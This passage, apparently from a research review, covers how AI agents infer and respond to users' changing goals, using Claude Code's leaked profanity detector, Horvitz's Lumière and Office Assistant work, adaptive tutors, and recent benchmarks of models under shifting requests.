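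Coding logs also miss some dissatisfied users. A developer who dislikes a piece of code may fix it without telling the agent, and Tang and colleagues could not count those cases. Baumann and colleagues may have missed some of the worst sessions, because a user who abandoned the agent's work entirely might never have saved the log. So an agent shouldn't treat silence as approval.

### Claude Code's list of swear words

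At the end of March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code by shipping a file with the program that contained the full, readable code (Kim, 2026, *The Claude Code Source Leak*). A spokesperson called it a packaging mistake and said it exposed no customer data, according to *Inside Claude Code*.

Developers who read the code found a list of swear words, insults and phrases such as "so frustrating" and "this sucks". The program checked each message against the list using a regular expression, a pattern that a computer matches against text character by character, and recorded a match as a sign of frustration. In Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, Kim, an independent developer, said that this costs almost nothing, whereas having a language model read every message would be expensive. He interpreted the result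 as a "product health metric" that let Anthropic see whether frustration rose or fell between releases, and said that it did not change the model's replies.

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, confirmed part of this. Tangermann's *Claude Leak Shows That Anthropic Is Tracking Users' Vulgar Language* quotes him as saying that Anthropic puts the signal on a dashboard and uses it to help judge whether people are having a good experience. The claim that the signal didn't affect replies comes from developers who read the leaked program, which wouldn't show everything Anthropic did with the records afterwards.

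Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights organisation, was more concerned about later uses. She told Scientific American that how a company uses such information is a separate question from how simple the detector is. She pointed out that older internet platforms used small signs of behaviour to decide what people saw and how to categorise them. A user who swears at a failed test has not agreed to have that information used for anything else.

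A Slashdot comment (2026) reproduces the pattern at length, as Claude quoted it to the commenter. If that version is right, the list would treat these invented messages as follows.

| Message | Flagged? | What the user probably means |
|---|---|---|
| "wtf, you deleted the tests" | Yes | Anger at the agent, with the same goal |
| "wtf, that actually worked" | Yes | Pleasant surprise |
| "There's an awful lot of duplicate code here" | Yes, because of "awful" | A description of the code |
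| "This is really frustrating" | No, because the list has only "so frustrating" | Frustration |
| "No, the other file" | No | A correction |
| "ok, the board call moved to 3" | No | Possibly a new goal |

The list would also miss polite complaints, most sarcasm and anything in another language, and it would flag a developer testing a profanity filter.

These errors matter less for a dashboard than for an agent. If the list consistently catches one frustrated message in five, a rise in matches after a new release still suggests that more users are frustrated. False alarms about "awful" code will be roughly as common before and after the release. The comparison could fail if the product attracted many new users who swear more, or less, than the old ones. An agent that changed its goal whenever it saw a match wouldn't benefit from this averaging, because each mistake would directly affect that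 user's task.

Rahat Chowdhury, another developer who examined the code, found a more detailed mood classifier that ran only for Anthropic's employees. When it classified an employee as frustrated, it prompted them to share the transcript. This is a cautious use of an uncertain signal, because the employee could decline and the task did not change.

### How much a cue tells the agent

The difficulty of acting on a cue is easiest to see with invented numbers. Suppose that 10% of a user's messages carry a changed goal. A certain cue, such as an irritated tone, appears in 60% of those messages and in 15% of the rest. Let C be the event that the goal has changed. By Bayes' theorem,

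P(C | cue) = (0.60 × 0.10) / (0.60 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.90) = 0.06 / 0.195 ≈ 0.31.

Out of 1,000 messages, the goal has changed in 100, and 60 of these show the cue. Of the other 900, 135 also show it. The agent sees the cue 195 times, but the goal has changed in only about 31% of those cases. The cue is four times as likely to appear in a message with a changed goal, but there are nine times as many messages without one.

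The probability that the cue means a changed goal depends heavily on how often goals change. A rate of 10% of messages may be too high for coding, since Baumann and colleagues attributed so few sessions to mind changers. If the rate were 1%, the same cue would mean a changed goal only about 4% of the time.

Several cues together are stronger evidence than one. In the original example, the odds that the goal has changed start at 1 to 9, and each cue of this strength multiplies them by four if the cues are independent. Two cues would raise the probability to 64% and three to 88%, just short of the 90% threshold for silently replacing the report. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a curt reply, a typing mistake and a swear word may all come from the same bad mood.

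A 31% probability could still justify a short question. But an agent that asked every time it saw the cue would ask after nearly 20% of messages, whereas Claude Code asks on about 3% of turns. More than two thirds of the agent's questions would be unnecessary, and it would still miss the 40 changed goals that came without the cue.

A rarer but more specific cue would help the agent more. If a kind of remark appeared in only 30% of messages where the goal had changed but in 1% of the others, seeing it would raise the probability of a changed goal to about 77%. "Nobody is going to read forty pages" is closer to this kind of cue than any swear word, because people seldom write it when they still want forty pages.

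## Early assistants that acted on guesses: Microsoft's Office Assistant and adaptive tutors

An agent that estimates a 31% chance that the user's goal has changed still has to decide whether to carry on, ask or change its plan. In the 1990s, Microsoft researchers worked on a similar decision, whether to show a page of instructions to someone stuck in a spreadsheet. They developed a careful rule for acting on guesses, but the best-known product of that research, the Office Assistant with its cartoon paperclip, did not follow it.

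### Watching people use Excel

Microsoft Research began the Lumière project in 1993. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes a prototype that inferred what Excel users needed help with. The researchers first tested whether human experts could do this. People of varying skill worked on spreadsheet tasks while an expert in another room watched a copy of their screen. The expert didn't know what the tasks were, but could type advice that appeared on a second monitor beside the user. The users believed the advice came from an experimental help system.

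The experts could work out users' goals, but they were usually unsure, and sometimes understood only after a period of confusion. Their mistakes caused problems because users took the advice seriously. Someone who received irrelevant advice about a feature often started trying it out. The expert then took this as proof that the guess was right and sent more advice of the same kind.

An agent could mislead itself in the same way. If it wrongly proposes a one-page summary of the quarterly report and the user replies "sure, let's see it", the reply doesn't show that the user wanted a summary all along. With practice, the experts gave less advice, broke it into small steps and began it with "if you are trying to do x".

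The studies also produced a list of useful signs. Someone who opens one menu after another is probably looking for a command. A sudden pause after a burst of activity may mean the person is stuck. If they undo a command or close a dialog box without using it, the last step probably had an effect they didn't want. The prototype could use these signs without detecting anyone's mood because they are all things people do.

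### From pauses to probabilities

The prototype combined the signs in a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by probabilities. In one small part of the network, a user who would welcome help is more likely to pause and to have searched through several menus. The user's expertise and the difficulty of the task affect how likely the user is to need help. People also pause when something unrelated distracts them, which makes a pause weaker evidence that they are stuck.

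Older signs counted for less, and the experts estimated how quickly each sign lost its relevance, in some cases as a half-life measured in the user's later actions. This makes sense for menu searches, because someone who was looking for a command twenty steps ago has probably found it or given up. It works less well for a remark about a deadline. If a user says the board call has moved to 3, that stays relevant until the call, however many messages come in between.

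The prototype covered about 40 problems that people have with Excel. If the user typed a question, it searched the question for about 600 terms and combined this evidence with evidence from the user's actions. It separately calculated the probability that the user wanted help at that moment, and opened a small window with suggestions when this probability passed a threshold.

Users could set the threshold for offering help. In *Lumiere Project*, Horvitz describes a "volume control" in the window, which a user could move towards "bother me less" or "bother me more". If the user ignored the window, it disappeared after a brief apology. The program then offered no more help until its best guesses about the user's needs changed.

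### What Microsoft released

Microsoft released the Office Assistant in January 1997 as part of Office 97. It was an animated character, by default a paperclip named Clippit, which became known as Clippy. Horvitz and colleagues list which parts of their research were included in the Office Assistant and which were left out.

| Part of the prototype | In the Office Assistant |
|---|---|
| Inferring the user's needs from probabilities | Kept, with broader but shallower models covering up to thousands of goals in each program |
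| Using information about the current document | Kept |
| Recognising patterns of actions over time | Reduced to a few simple, recent actions |
| Combining a typed question with recent actions | Dropped |
| Keeping a lasting profile of the user's skills | Dropped |
| Offering help once the user probably wants it | Dropped, so the inference helped only users who asked |

The paperclip still appeared without being asked because the Office team had added a simpler system that used fixed rules to show it with tips. Horvitz recalls that the researchers worried about this plan because they expected the tips to distract people.

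The best-known tip appeared when someone started a new document, typed "Dear" and a name, and pressed return. The paperclip then displayed a message that the user seemed to be writing a letter, with an offer of help. Steven Sinofsky, who worked on Office at the time, calls this tip "really the mistake" in *042. Clippy, The F\*cking Clown*. The team had thought it acceptable because Word already advertised its letter-writing feature in a yellow bar. Users who accepted got a complicated series of forms, with many options that they mostly ignored.

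The Office Assistant was probably right most of the time when it guessed that a user was writing a letter, since people rarely begin anything else with a greeting like "Dear Ms Lopez". But someone who is writing a letter doesn't necessarily want help with it. Horvitz and colleagues had distinguished a user's goal, which is the task the user is attending to, from a need, which is information or an automated action that would save the user time or effort. The Assistant inferred the goal from the greeting and assumed that the user also needed help.

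Luke Swartz, a Stanford student, interviewed Word users and ran an experiment to find out why people disliked the paperclip. According to The Harvard Crimson's *What Not to Do With a Paper Clip*, Swartz considered its tip about writing letters its main fault. One Harvard student complained of having "learned how to write letters in grade two". Swartz concluded that an assistant should let people feel in control and follow human rules of etiquette, though some users had found the paperclip helpful or even entertaining. Microsoft stopped turning the Assistant on by default in April 2001, according to Tom's Hardware's *Clippy, Microsoft’s hapless Office assistant, was retired 25 years ago today* (2026).

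The people involved disagree about why the Office Assistant failed. A Microsoft researcher later told The Economist that Office had used too little of the research. Sinofsky considers the product as much the researchers' work as the Office team's, and thinks the artificial intelligence of the time was inadequate for programs with so many commands. The letter tip followed a fixed rule, so it can't show which explanation is right. Office 97 also left out the part of Lumière that estimated whether a user wanted help, so the reaction to the paperclip is poor evidence about whether people would have accepted a version that included it.

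### Horvitz's rule for acting on a guess

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) generalized the decision and applied it in LookOut, a program that worked alongside Microsoft's e-mail and calendar software. When a user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to schedule something. It had learned to do this from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Depending on the probability, it did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for them to check.

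Horvitz's rule is to choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, weighted by how probable they are. Let p be the probability, given the evidence, that the user has a certain goal. The expected utility of acting to serve that goal is

p · x + (1 − p) · y,

where x is the value of acting when the user has the goal and y is its value when they don't. Doing nothing and asking have equations of the same form. Each option's expected utility changes along a straight line as the probability rises, and the best choice changes where two lines cross.

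For the board call, p is the probability that the user's goal has changed and they no longer want the full report. The values below are invented.

| Option | If the goal has not changed | If the goal has changed | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on with the report | 1 | 0 | 1 − p |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Revise the goal | −1 | 1 | 2p − 1 |

Asking is worth 0.8 in both cases because the agent then does the right thing but interrupts the user. Carrying on is better than asking when p is below 0.2, because 1 − p is then more than 0.8. Revising is better than asking when p is above 0.9, because 2p − 1 is then more than 0.8. Between 0.2 and 0.9, the agent should ask.

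In the earlier example of an irritated tone, p was 0.31. At that value, carrying on is worth 0.69, asking 0.8 and revising −0.38, so the agent should ask, though asking is only slightly better than carrying on. If the user is concentrating so hard that an interruption would reduce the value of asking to 0.65, the agent should carry on.

Having the option to ask makes a large difference. An agent that could only carry on or revise would switch to revising at p = 2/3, where each option is worth just 0.33. At that point, it would replace the report even though there was still a one in three chance that the user wanted it.

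The upper threshold also depends on how easily the user can reverse a mistake. Suppose the agent keeps the unfinished report and writes the summary in a separate file. A wrong revision then wastes only some time, and its utility is 0.5 instead of −1. Revising has an expected utility of p + 0.5(1 − p), or 0.5 + 0.5p, which is more than 0.8 when p is above 0.6. At p = 0.31, revising has an expected utility of about 0.66, so asking is still better.

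Horvitz points out that the values change with the user's circumstances. Failing to act does more harm when the user is rushed. If carrying on with an unwanted report just before the call is worth −0.5 instead of 0, the expected utility of carrying on becomes 1 − 1.5p, and the agent should start asking at about p = 0.13. But an unwanted action does more harm when the user is absorbed in something else. A user preparing for a board call may well be both rushed and absorbed, so the agent can't treat urgency alone as a reason to interrupt.

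An uncertain assistant can also do part of the job. When LookOut couldn't tell which day a message referred to, it opened the calendar at the most likely week and left the user to choose. An agent halfway through the quarterly report could similarly write the sections that the board is most likely to discuss next. If the user still wants all forty pages, the agent can then write the rest, and only the order of the work will have changed.

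### What the rule leaves out

The rule depends on a good estimate of p, which agents may not have. If an agent believes p is 0.31 when it is really 0.04, it asks a question, which is worth 0.8, when carrying on would have been worth 0.96. The loss is small but adds up over many messages. Overconfidence near the upper threshold does more damage. An agent that believes p is 0.95 when it is really 0.6 will revise the goal, which is worth only 0.2, instead of asking. The small models that kept giving the same answer about Reddit comments on which people disagreed would be prone to this mistake.

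Even with a good estimate of p, the probability that the goal has changed, an agent may not know what the new goal is. It might be 95% sure that the user no longer wants the full report, and 70% sure that, if so, they want a one-page summary. The summary has only about a 67% chance of being right. If a right result is worth 1 and any other is worth −1, delivering the summary has an expected utility of 0.33, so the agent should still ask.

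The calculation also treats each decision separately, although a question that is harmless once may be maddening the tenth time. Suppose each question makes the next one worth 0.02 less. An agent that keeps meeting cues with p = 0.31 should then stop asking after six questions, because a seventh would be worth 0.68 and carrying on is worth 0.69. The value of 0.8 for asking assumes that the user answers clearly, unlike the first officer of Flight 052, who said "I guess so."

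Horvitz made interruptions less disruptive partly by timing them. He found that people spent more time on longer messages before opening the calendar, up to a limit, and LookOut delayed its offers accordingly. If the user didn't answer a question, LookOut made an apologetic gesture and disappeared, but it waited longer before doing so when it estimated that the user probably wanted the service. An agent writing a report could save a minor question until the end of a section, but it should ask about a possible deadline immediately.

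Someone also has to assign a value to each outcome. LookOut came with default values, but users could change them or set the two thresholds directly. Few people could rate how bad an unwanted summary is on a scale from −1 to 1, but many could give an instruction such as "always check with me before you change the format".

A company that sets the values its assistant acts on may not choose the ones its users would. According to Sinofsky, customers often wrote to Microsoft to request features that Office already had, so the Office team had a good reason to advertise them. Someone who only wants to finish a letter gains little from such advertising. If the team had used Horvitz's rule but counted each feature a user discovered as a benefit, the paperclip might have interrupted people just as often.

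### A tutor that listened for uncertainty

Horvitz's papers explain how to decide when to help, but don't compare how well people work with and without the help. Researchers have made that comparison with computer tutors, because they can assign students to different versions at random and test what the students learned.

Kate Forbes-Riley and Diane Litman at the University of Pittsburgh ran a series of experiments with ITSPOKE, a tutor that discusses physics problems aloud. The ordinary version moves on after a correct answer and explains after a wrong one. The adaptive version also explains when a student is right but sounds unsure. In an example from *Evaluating a Spoken Dialogue System* (Litman and Forbes-Riley, 2014), the tutor asks which forces act on a man after he lets go of his keys. When the student answers "gravity" as if it were a question, the tutor confirms the answer and then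 explains it.

Forbes-Riley and Litman, in *Student Uncertainty*, report a first experiment with 60 students. A hidden person listened to the answers and judged which sounded uncertain, so speech recognition errors couldn't affect the result. One group received extra explanations after correct but uncertain answers, and another only after wrong answers. A third also received them after a random 15% of correct answers, which made it possible to tell whether any benefit came from responding to uncertainty or merely from extra teaching. All three groups learned about equally well. The researchers suspected that a single problem, lasting 20 to 25 minutes, was too short to produce a difference.

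Another experiment with a hidden listener had a better result. *Designing and evaluating a wizarded uncertainty-adaptive spoken dialogue tutoring system* (Forbes-Riley and Litman, 2011) found that responding to students' uncertainty significantly improved learning. *Adapting to Multiple Affective States in Spoken Dialogue* (Forbes-Riley and Litman, 2012) gives p = 0.001 for the difference from the ordinary tutor. But the researchers had tried two ways of responding, and a later analysis showed that only one increased learning, and only among women.

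The benefit shrank when software replaced the hidden listener. The automated tutor inferred uncertainty from the sound of the student's voice, word choice, hedging phrases and the course of the dialogue. *I Feel Your Pain*, by D'Mello, Blanchard and colleagues, reports that in a trial with 72 students, those who used the tutor learned slightly but not significantly more than the two comparison groups. In *Benefits and challenges of real-time uncertainty detection and adaptation*, Forbes-Riley and Litman (2011) found a significant gain for only some of the students. Forbes-Riley and Litman attributed this to detection errors, which caused the tutor to miss many chances to respond. When the tutor correctly detected uncertainty and responded, students' performance on the immediate material improved.

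An older experiment by Pon-Barry and colleagues, which *Student Uncertainty* also discusses, suggests a different explanation. Their tutor, which taught damage control on ships, could remind students of earlier material or restate a correct answer in other words. Students learned significantly more when the tutor did this after every answer, but not when it did so only after signs of uncertainty such as "um", "I think" or a long delay. Forbes-Riley and Litman attribute the second result to a crude detector and to responses that were too brief. The extra help may also have been useful to everyone, so confident-sounding students may have lost out when the tutor withheld it.

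An agent that puts a one-page summary at the front of every long report doesn't have to guess which users want one. This works only for help that takes little effort to provide and is easy to ignore.

### Different effects on different students

Litman and Forbes-Riley later tested an automated tutor that also responded to disengagement, such as a student answering "same same same". It gave the student a progress chart or an easier question, along with a short tip. Each of the 67 students used one of three versions. The table shows how much of the possible improvement they made between tests before and after the lessons.

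| Students | Responded to neither state | Responded to disengagement | Responded to disengagement and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 67 | 46.6% | 51.4% | 53.2% |
| 28 men | 38.7% | 62.2% | 58.8% |
| 39 women | 54.6% | 40.6% | 47.5% |

The differences for all students together could easily be due to chance (p = 0.62), but the effect differed significantly between men and women (p = 0.02). Men learned more when the tutor responded to disengagement. Women scored lower with the adaptive versions than with the ordinary one, but not significantly. Litman and Forbes-Riley suggest that designers should take gender into account, but that would be premature, because each group in the table's last two rows contained only 7 to 16 people, and women had benefited in the earlier experiment. The two experiments also tested responses to different states, so they can't confirm each other.

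D'Mello and colleagues tested a tutor that responded to a wider range of feelings. Affective AutoTutor checked a student's typed answers, facial expression and body movements for signs of boredom, confusion and frustration. It identified the student's state correctly about half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for guessing. It then displayed messages that encouraged the student and attributed the difficulty to the material or the tutor. A confused student might read that "some of this material can be confusing" and that they would get it if they kept going. An animated face showed a matching expression.

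The researchers randomly assigned 84 students to this tutor or the original AutoTutor for two half-hour sessions. Students who started with little knowledge of the subject learned more from the emotional version, but only in the second session, when its advantage was about 0.7 standard deviations. Students with more knowledge did worse with it in the first session and did not benefit in the second. Perhaps encouragement helps people who have already run into trouble and distracts people who are doing well. If so, an agent should be slow to console a user who has merely sent a short message.

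D'Mello and colleagues describe another experiment, with a tutor called GazeTutor. It used an eye tracker to detect when students stopped looking at the lesson, then told them to pay attention and repeated what they had missed. Each of 48 students used GazeTutor for some topics and an ordinary version for others. They did better on questions that required deep reasoning after using GazeTutor. Students with high academic aptitude learned substantially more overall with it, while those with low aptitude learned somewhat less. So the results don't support a general rule that either weak or strong students need adaptive help more.

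All these tutors predate today's language models, which are far better at understanding what a student says. But most agents work from text, without the tone of voice, facial expressions and eye movements that the tutors used. The tutors also made smaller changes than an agent does when it replaces a report. They added an explanation, encouragement or a reminder, but kept to the same lesson even when a student seemed bored. Their successes therefore support adjusting the manner or details of a task, but provide little evidence about whether an agent should change the task's goal.

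The students' opinions were not a reliable guide to which response helped them. In *A user modeling-based performance analysis of a wizarded uncertainty-adaptive dialogue system corpus*, Forbes-Riley and Litman (2009) compared two versions of ITSPOKE that responded differently to uncertainty. Students with less expertise learned more from one version but preferred the other.

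## Tests in which the user's task changes mid-conversation

Some recent tests of language models change the task partway through. In most of them, a simulated user alters the request during the conversation, and the researchers check whether the model's final answer fits the latest version.

### Building a conversation backwards

In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) split a request into a function f, the job the user has in mind, and a set of arguments C, the details of that job. At any point, the user has revealed only some of these arguments. The request can then change in three ways.

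| Kind of change | What happens to f and C | Example from the paper | A similar message about the quarterly report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detail revealed | Both stay the same, but the agent learns more of C | "I am vegan", after asking for a restaurant in New York | "The board wants everything in euros" |
| Detail revised | A value in C changes | New York becomes Brooklyn | "Use the March figures, not February's" |
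| Task switched | f changes, and some of C carries over | Finding a restaurant becomes booking a table | "Leave the report and write me one page of talking points" |

Only the switch clearly changes the task's goal. A user who reveals a detail wanted it all along but hadn't yet told the agent.

Writing such conversations by hand is expensive, and people may disagree about the right final answer. Tack and colleagues avoided both difficulties by starting from existing test problems with known answers and working backwards. The original problem becomes the user's final request. A language model then writes the earlier part of the conversation, in which the user might give a wrong value and later correct it, or finish a related task first. If the original problem concerns Brooklyn, the user might begin by asking about New York. By the last message, the user has stated every detail of the original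 problem, so its known answer is still correct.

The researchers did this with 200 school mathematics problems, 100 database queries, 100 difficult search questions and 50 software repairs. In the main test each kind of change happened twice, so a conversation had up to seven user messages. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when a model received the whole problem at once, and the percentage after six changes.

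| Model | Mathematics | Databases | Search | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |

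The mathematics results are the most consistent. All nine models in the study solved at least 95% of the problems when given each problem in full, and none solved more than 83% after the changes.

The software results vary much more. Gemini's two-point drop is a single task out of 50. GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 scored zero, but not necessarily because they misunderstood the user. They could make 100 tool calls after each message and ran out before finishing. Fewer than 4 of every 100 calls ran or edited code, and the rest searched and read files. The researchers gave DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 200 calls because they hit the limit more often, so DeepSeek's unchanged score isn't directly comparable with the zeros.

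### Which changes cause trouble

Tack and colleagues also tested each kind of change separately and concluded that switching tasks is consistently the hardest. In mathematics, this was true of GPT 5.5, which scored 87.5% after two switches, compared with 96% after two revealed details and 97% after two revisions. The database results were similar. In the search questions, however, GPT 5.5 fell from 65% to 46% when the user revealed details gradually, but only to 62% when the user switched tasks. In software, it did slightly better after revisions (90%) than when it got the whole problem at once (86%), a difference of two tasks.

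A model can fail after a switch because it misidentifies the user's current request, or because it identifies the request correctly but still can't fulfill it. To separate these causes, the researchers had GPT 5.1 state the user's current request after each message in the mathematics conversations. It was right 98% of the time with two revealed details, 96% with two revisions and 82% with two switches. In another test, they gave GPT 5.5 an exact statement of the current request with each database message. Its score after two switches rose from 65% to 75%, still below the 80% it scored when given the whole problem at once. The earlier conversation can apparently hurt a model's performance even when the model has an exact statement of the request.

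### Long conversations and old requirements

Conversations with more changes are usually longer, and models may do worse in long conversations anyway. *When Users Change Their Minds* tested whether length explains the drop in performance. Its simulated users replace some requirements and withdraw others. The test includes a withdrawn requirement only if obeying it would change how the final answer is judged.

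Eight models got full marks on 58% to 64% of 125 tasks when they received the final version of each task directly, and on only 18% to 26% in the hardest conversations. But hard conversations were also longer, averaging 37 turns in a preliminary study, compared with 13 for easy ones.

The researchers therefore wrote another set of conversations in which the user stated the whole task at the start and then kept confirming that nothing had changed. These had as many turns as the conversations with changes, and the user's messages had a similar total length. Qwen3.5-122B scored 0.778 out of 1 with a single message. It averaged 0.734 in the conversations without changes and 0.469 in those with them, so length explains only about a seventh of the total drop.

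School mathematics was an exception. The model scored 0.952 with a single message and 0.667 in long conversations, whether or not the task changed. The researchers attribute the drop to the model committing to an answer too early. The test had only 21 mathematics problems, but it suggests that conversation length may explain some of the large mathematics losses that Tack and colleagues found. Length is unlikely to explain most of those losses, though, because their conversations were much shorter and GPT 5.5 lost only three points when the user revealed details without changing anything.

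### Keeping a list of what the user still wants

An agent could try to avoid these errors by keeping an up-to-date list of requirements. The researchers built a tool, StateForge, that revises such a list after every message and gives it to the model just before the newest message. If the user withdraws a requirement, the tool also removes any conclusions that depended on it. For example, if the board no longer wants the report in euros, the tool should also remove the exchange rate.

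In a separate run on the same 125 tasks, StateForge raised Qwen3.5-122B's average score from 0.367 to 0.467, about a quarter of the way to the 0.778 the model scored with a single message. A perfectly accurate list raised the score to 0.549. Two existing tools that shorten the conversation's history made little difference, with scores of 0.354 and 0.392. A summary may preserve both an old value and its replacement, so the model has to work out which is current.

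Making the model go over the requirements again before it answers may be enough, even without the list. StateForge and a plain recap of the conversation both do this, and in a later run they scored 0.428 and 0.441, a difference small enough to be chance. In *TurnFlow*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) found less benefit from such aids. They tested reminders to track the request, visible summaries and self-correction on 200 scenarios. Summaries improved one model's pass rate by 7.3 points, but no aid improved the overall rate by more than 0.6 points.

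In one test in *When Users Change Their Minds*, an agent uses tools to complete tasks such as deliveries. Its partial-credit score fell from 0.697 to 0.594 when the simulated user changed the task during the conversation, but was 0.720 when the user also repeated the complete request at the end. Few real users will do that unprompted, but an agent could restate the request for them, for example by asking, "So that's one page, in euros, by 2:30?"

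Some evidence suggests that people like to see such a list. *OnGoal* (Coscia, Guo and colleagues, 2025) presents a chat interface that displays the goals it has inferred from a user's messages and shows how well each reply meets them. In a writing task with 20 participants, those using it spent less time and effort than those using an ordinary chat window. The study is small, but participants could notice a wrong inference by glancing at the screen.

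### How quickly an agent adapts

A final score doesn't show how long the agent spent on the wrong task. *AgentChangeBench* (Rana, Man and colleagues, 2025) measures this with simulated customers of banks, airlines and shops. After a customer changes goal, it counts the turns until the agent acknowledges the new goal, until it first uses a relevant tool, and until it achieves the goal. In the paper's example, the customer changes goal at turn 10, and the agent acknowledges this at turn 12, uses a relevant tool at turn 13 and finishes at turn 15, so the three recovery times are 2, 3 and 5 turns.

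The three times are more informative than the "recovery rate" that Rana and colleagues also report. They count an agent as having recovered if it acknowledges the new goal and doesn't pass the customer to a human. An agent that replied "Sure, a one-page summary" and then wrote all forty pages would therefore count as having recovered. GPT-4o, now an old model, recovered from 92.2% of the changes in one set of airline tasks, but it averaged 59.5% on those tasks, even with credit for partial success.

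### "Wait, I forgot to mention"

Most of these simulated users say that they are changing something. Tack and colleagues gave their user a stock of opening phrases, including "Wait, I forgot to mention" for a new detail and "Now let's think about this" for a new task. In *When Users Change Their Minds*, the user states each scheduled change. Rana and colleagues acknowledge that the goal changes in their test are "often explicitly signaled". In one of their sample conversations, the customer's first message asks the agent to unlock a card and then dispute a charge, yet they count the dispute as a change of goal.

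These tests therefore measure whether an agent acts on a change the user has stated, which is easier than noticing one the user has only hinted at. Low scores are still informative, because an agent that loses track of stated changes will probably do no better with hints. But even a perfect score wouldn't show that the agent could interpret a hint like "ok, the board call moved to 3".

### When the user doesn't announce the change

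Chen and colleagues included scenarios in which the user never says that the goal needs to change. In one, a beginner wants a simple Excel tracker for a shop's stock. The user then asks to add barcode scanning, a link to the shop's payment system, and eventually demand forecasting. Finally, the user asks for a timetable to build it all within a couple of months. Each request sounds small, but together they amount to a large software project, and a model passes only if it says that the timetable won't work.

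The nine models passed between 87% and 96% of the scenarios that required them only to keep track of stated requirements. They averaged 24.6% on requests that had grown too large, and 25.0% when the user had moved on to practical details but the model needed to return to an earlier decision. For instance, a user might be arranging removal vans after mentioning something that makes the house move itself a bad idea. Kimi-K3 had the highest score on this last type, 54.4%. A model listed as OAI-5.5 had the best score on stated requirements, 96%, but scored 12.3% when it needed to return to an earlier decision.

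The researchers deliberately made these scenarios hard, and they decided what the right response was. Human reviewers approved 87 of 100 sampled scenarios on all three criteria, so perhaps one in eight is questionable. Some users would also rather have the timetable than a warning. Still, many of the models' failures disappeared when the researchers put the same facts into a single message, so the models could often identify the problem but missed it after several turns of going along with the user.

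The missing information can also lie outside the conversation. In one scenario by Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, a user asks the agent to connect a colleague's AirPods so that the two of them can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. The agent should discover and correct two settings: the phone sends different sound to each ear, and the volume is louder on one side. It must also restart the podcast, because changing the sound setting pauses it. The best model passed 48.3% of the scenarios but met 72.7% of the individual requirements on average, so it often did most of the job and missed one part.

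Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partial failures and found that agents often didn't look around enough before acting, missed related settings, or changed a setting without considering whether the change should be temporary. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of the scenarios, while the newer GPT-5.1 passed only 20.5%. A sensible person might well ask before changing someone's hearing-related settings, but the agents couldn't ask the user anything, so the test is a poor guide to whether they should infer a need or check it first.

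*AURA* (2026) comes closer to the indirect requests that Grice and Searle described, by testing questions whose literal answer may not be what the person needs. Someone who asks "Where is Maria?" may want to know whether she is free to talk. On 100 such questions, a system that gave only the literal answer scored 0.223 out of 1 for meeting the unstated need. A system that could look up more information scored 0.733, and one that also inferred the person's intention scored 0.804. Inferring intention helped most on questions about where someone was, raising the score by 0.29.

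GPT-4o-mini, an older language model, did the scoring, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. This kind of inference also does little harm when it is wrong, since a user who only wanted Maria's room number only has to read one extra fact, that she is in a meeting until four.

### Impatient and confused users

Rana and colleagues gave some of their customers a personality as well as a goal. One is impatient and says things like "I need this done quickly", while another is easily distracted and says "Oh wait, actually". The published figures conflict, so they don't show whether agents adapt less well to difficult customers. The recovery rate for the distracted customer is 58.5% in a table and 90.7% in the text.

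*Beyond Oracle Communication* treats impatience as a limit on what the agent can do. The simulated user starts with a patience budget b, and each question or proposal a lowers it by a cost c:

bₜ₊₁ = bₜ − c(aₜ).

A rejected proposal uses up more of the user's patience than a question does. When too little patience is left for either, the agent must act on what it knows. The user may also change their mind without fully saying so, either as their patience runs down or because the agent's question made them reconsider. For example, "Do you need all the divisions?" might prompt a user to consider leaving some out for the first time. Such changes are more realistic than scheduled ones, but patience in the test is still only a number, and the agent isn't judged on whether it recognises irritation in the user's words.

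### Whether asking improves the result

The same study provides some of the best evidence on clarifying questions. The researchers gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro several methods for deciding what to ask and compared the resulting agents with one that never asked. The table shows the percentage of tasks that four of these agents completed as the user wanted.

| Agent | Online shopping | Retail customer service | Airline customer service |
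|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 52.5 | 49.9 | 46.6 |
| Just Ask, a simple method | 54.8 | 67.6 | 55.3 |
| Belief Graph | 45.6 | 62.3 | 51.1 |
| Self-Evolving Playbook, which learns across tasks | 58.0 | 71.4 | 59.5 |

Asking helped most in customer service, where the agent changes orders and bookings. The researchers think this is because misunderstanding what the user wants does more damage there. When the goal changed without notice in the retail tasks, the agent that never asked succeeded 33% of the time, while Just Ask succeeded 56% of the time. This supports asking over carrying on, at least when the user answers honestly and the agent has no other way to learn of the change.

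But in online shopping, Belief Graph did worse than not asking at all. It may have learned too little from users, drawing out only 14% of their hidden requirements compared with 34% for Just Ask, and then acted on its own wrong guesses. Lost patience alone doesn't explain the result, since users had more patience left than with any other method that asked questions. Even the better methods wasted many questions. In the shopping tasks, no method used more than 46% of its questions to ask for information it still needed.

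*π-Bench* offers a useful way to record what happened to each unstated need. The agent may meet it without asking, ask a focused question that reveals it, or do neither, so that the user has to bring it up. A test that counted only completed tasks would treat all three the same, although in the last case the user has to do the agent's work. Ranking agents by completed tasks can also give a different order from ranking them by dialogue quality, as it did in *ToolTurns* (2026), a test with 2,620 vague requests.

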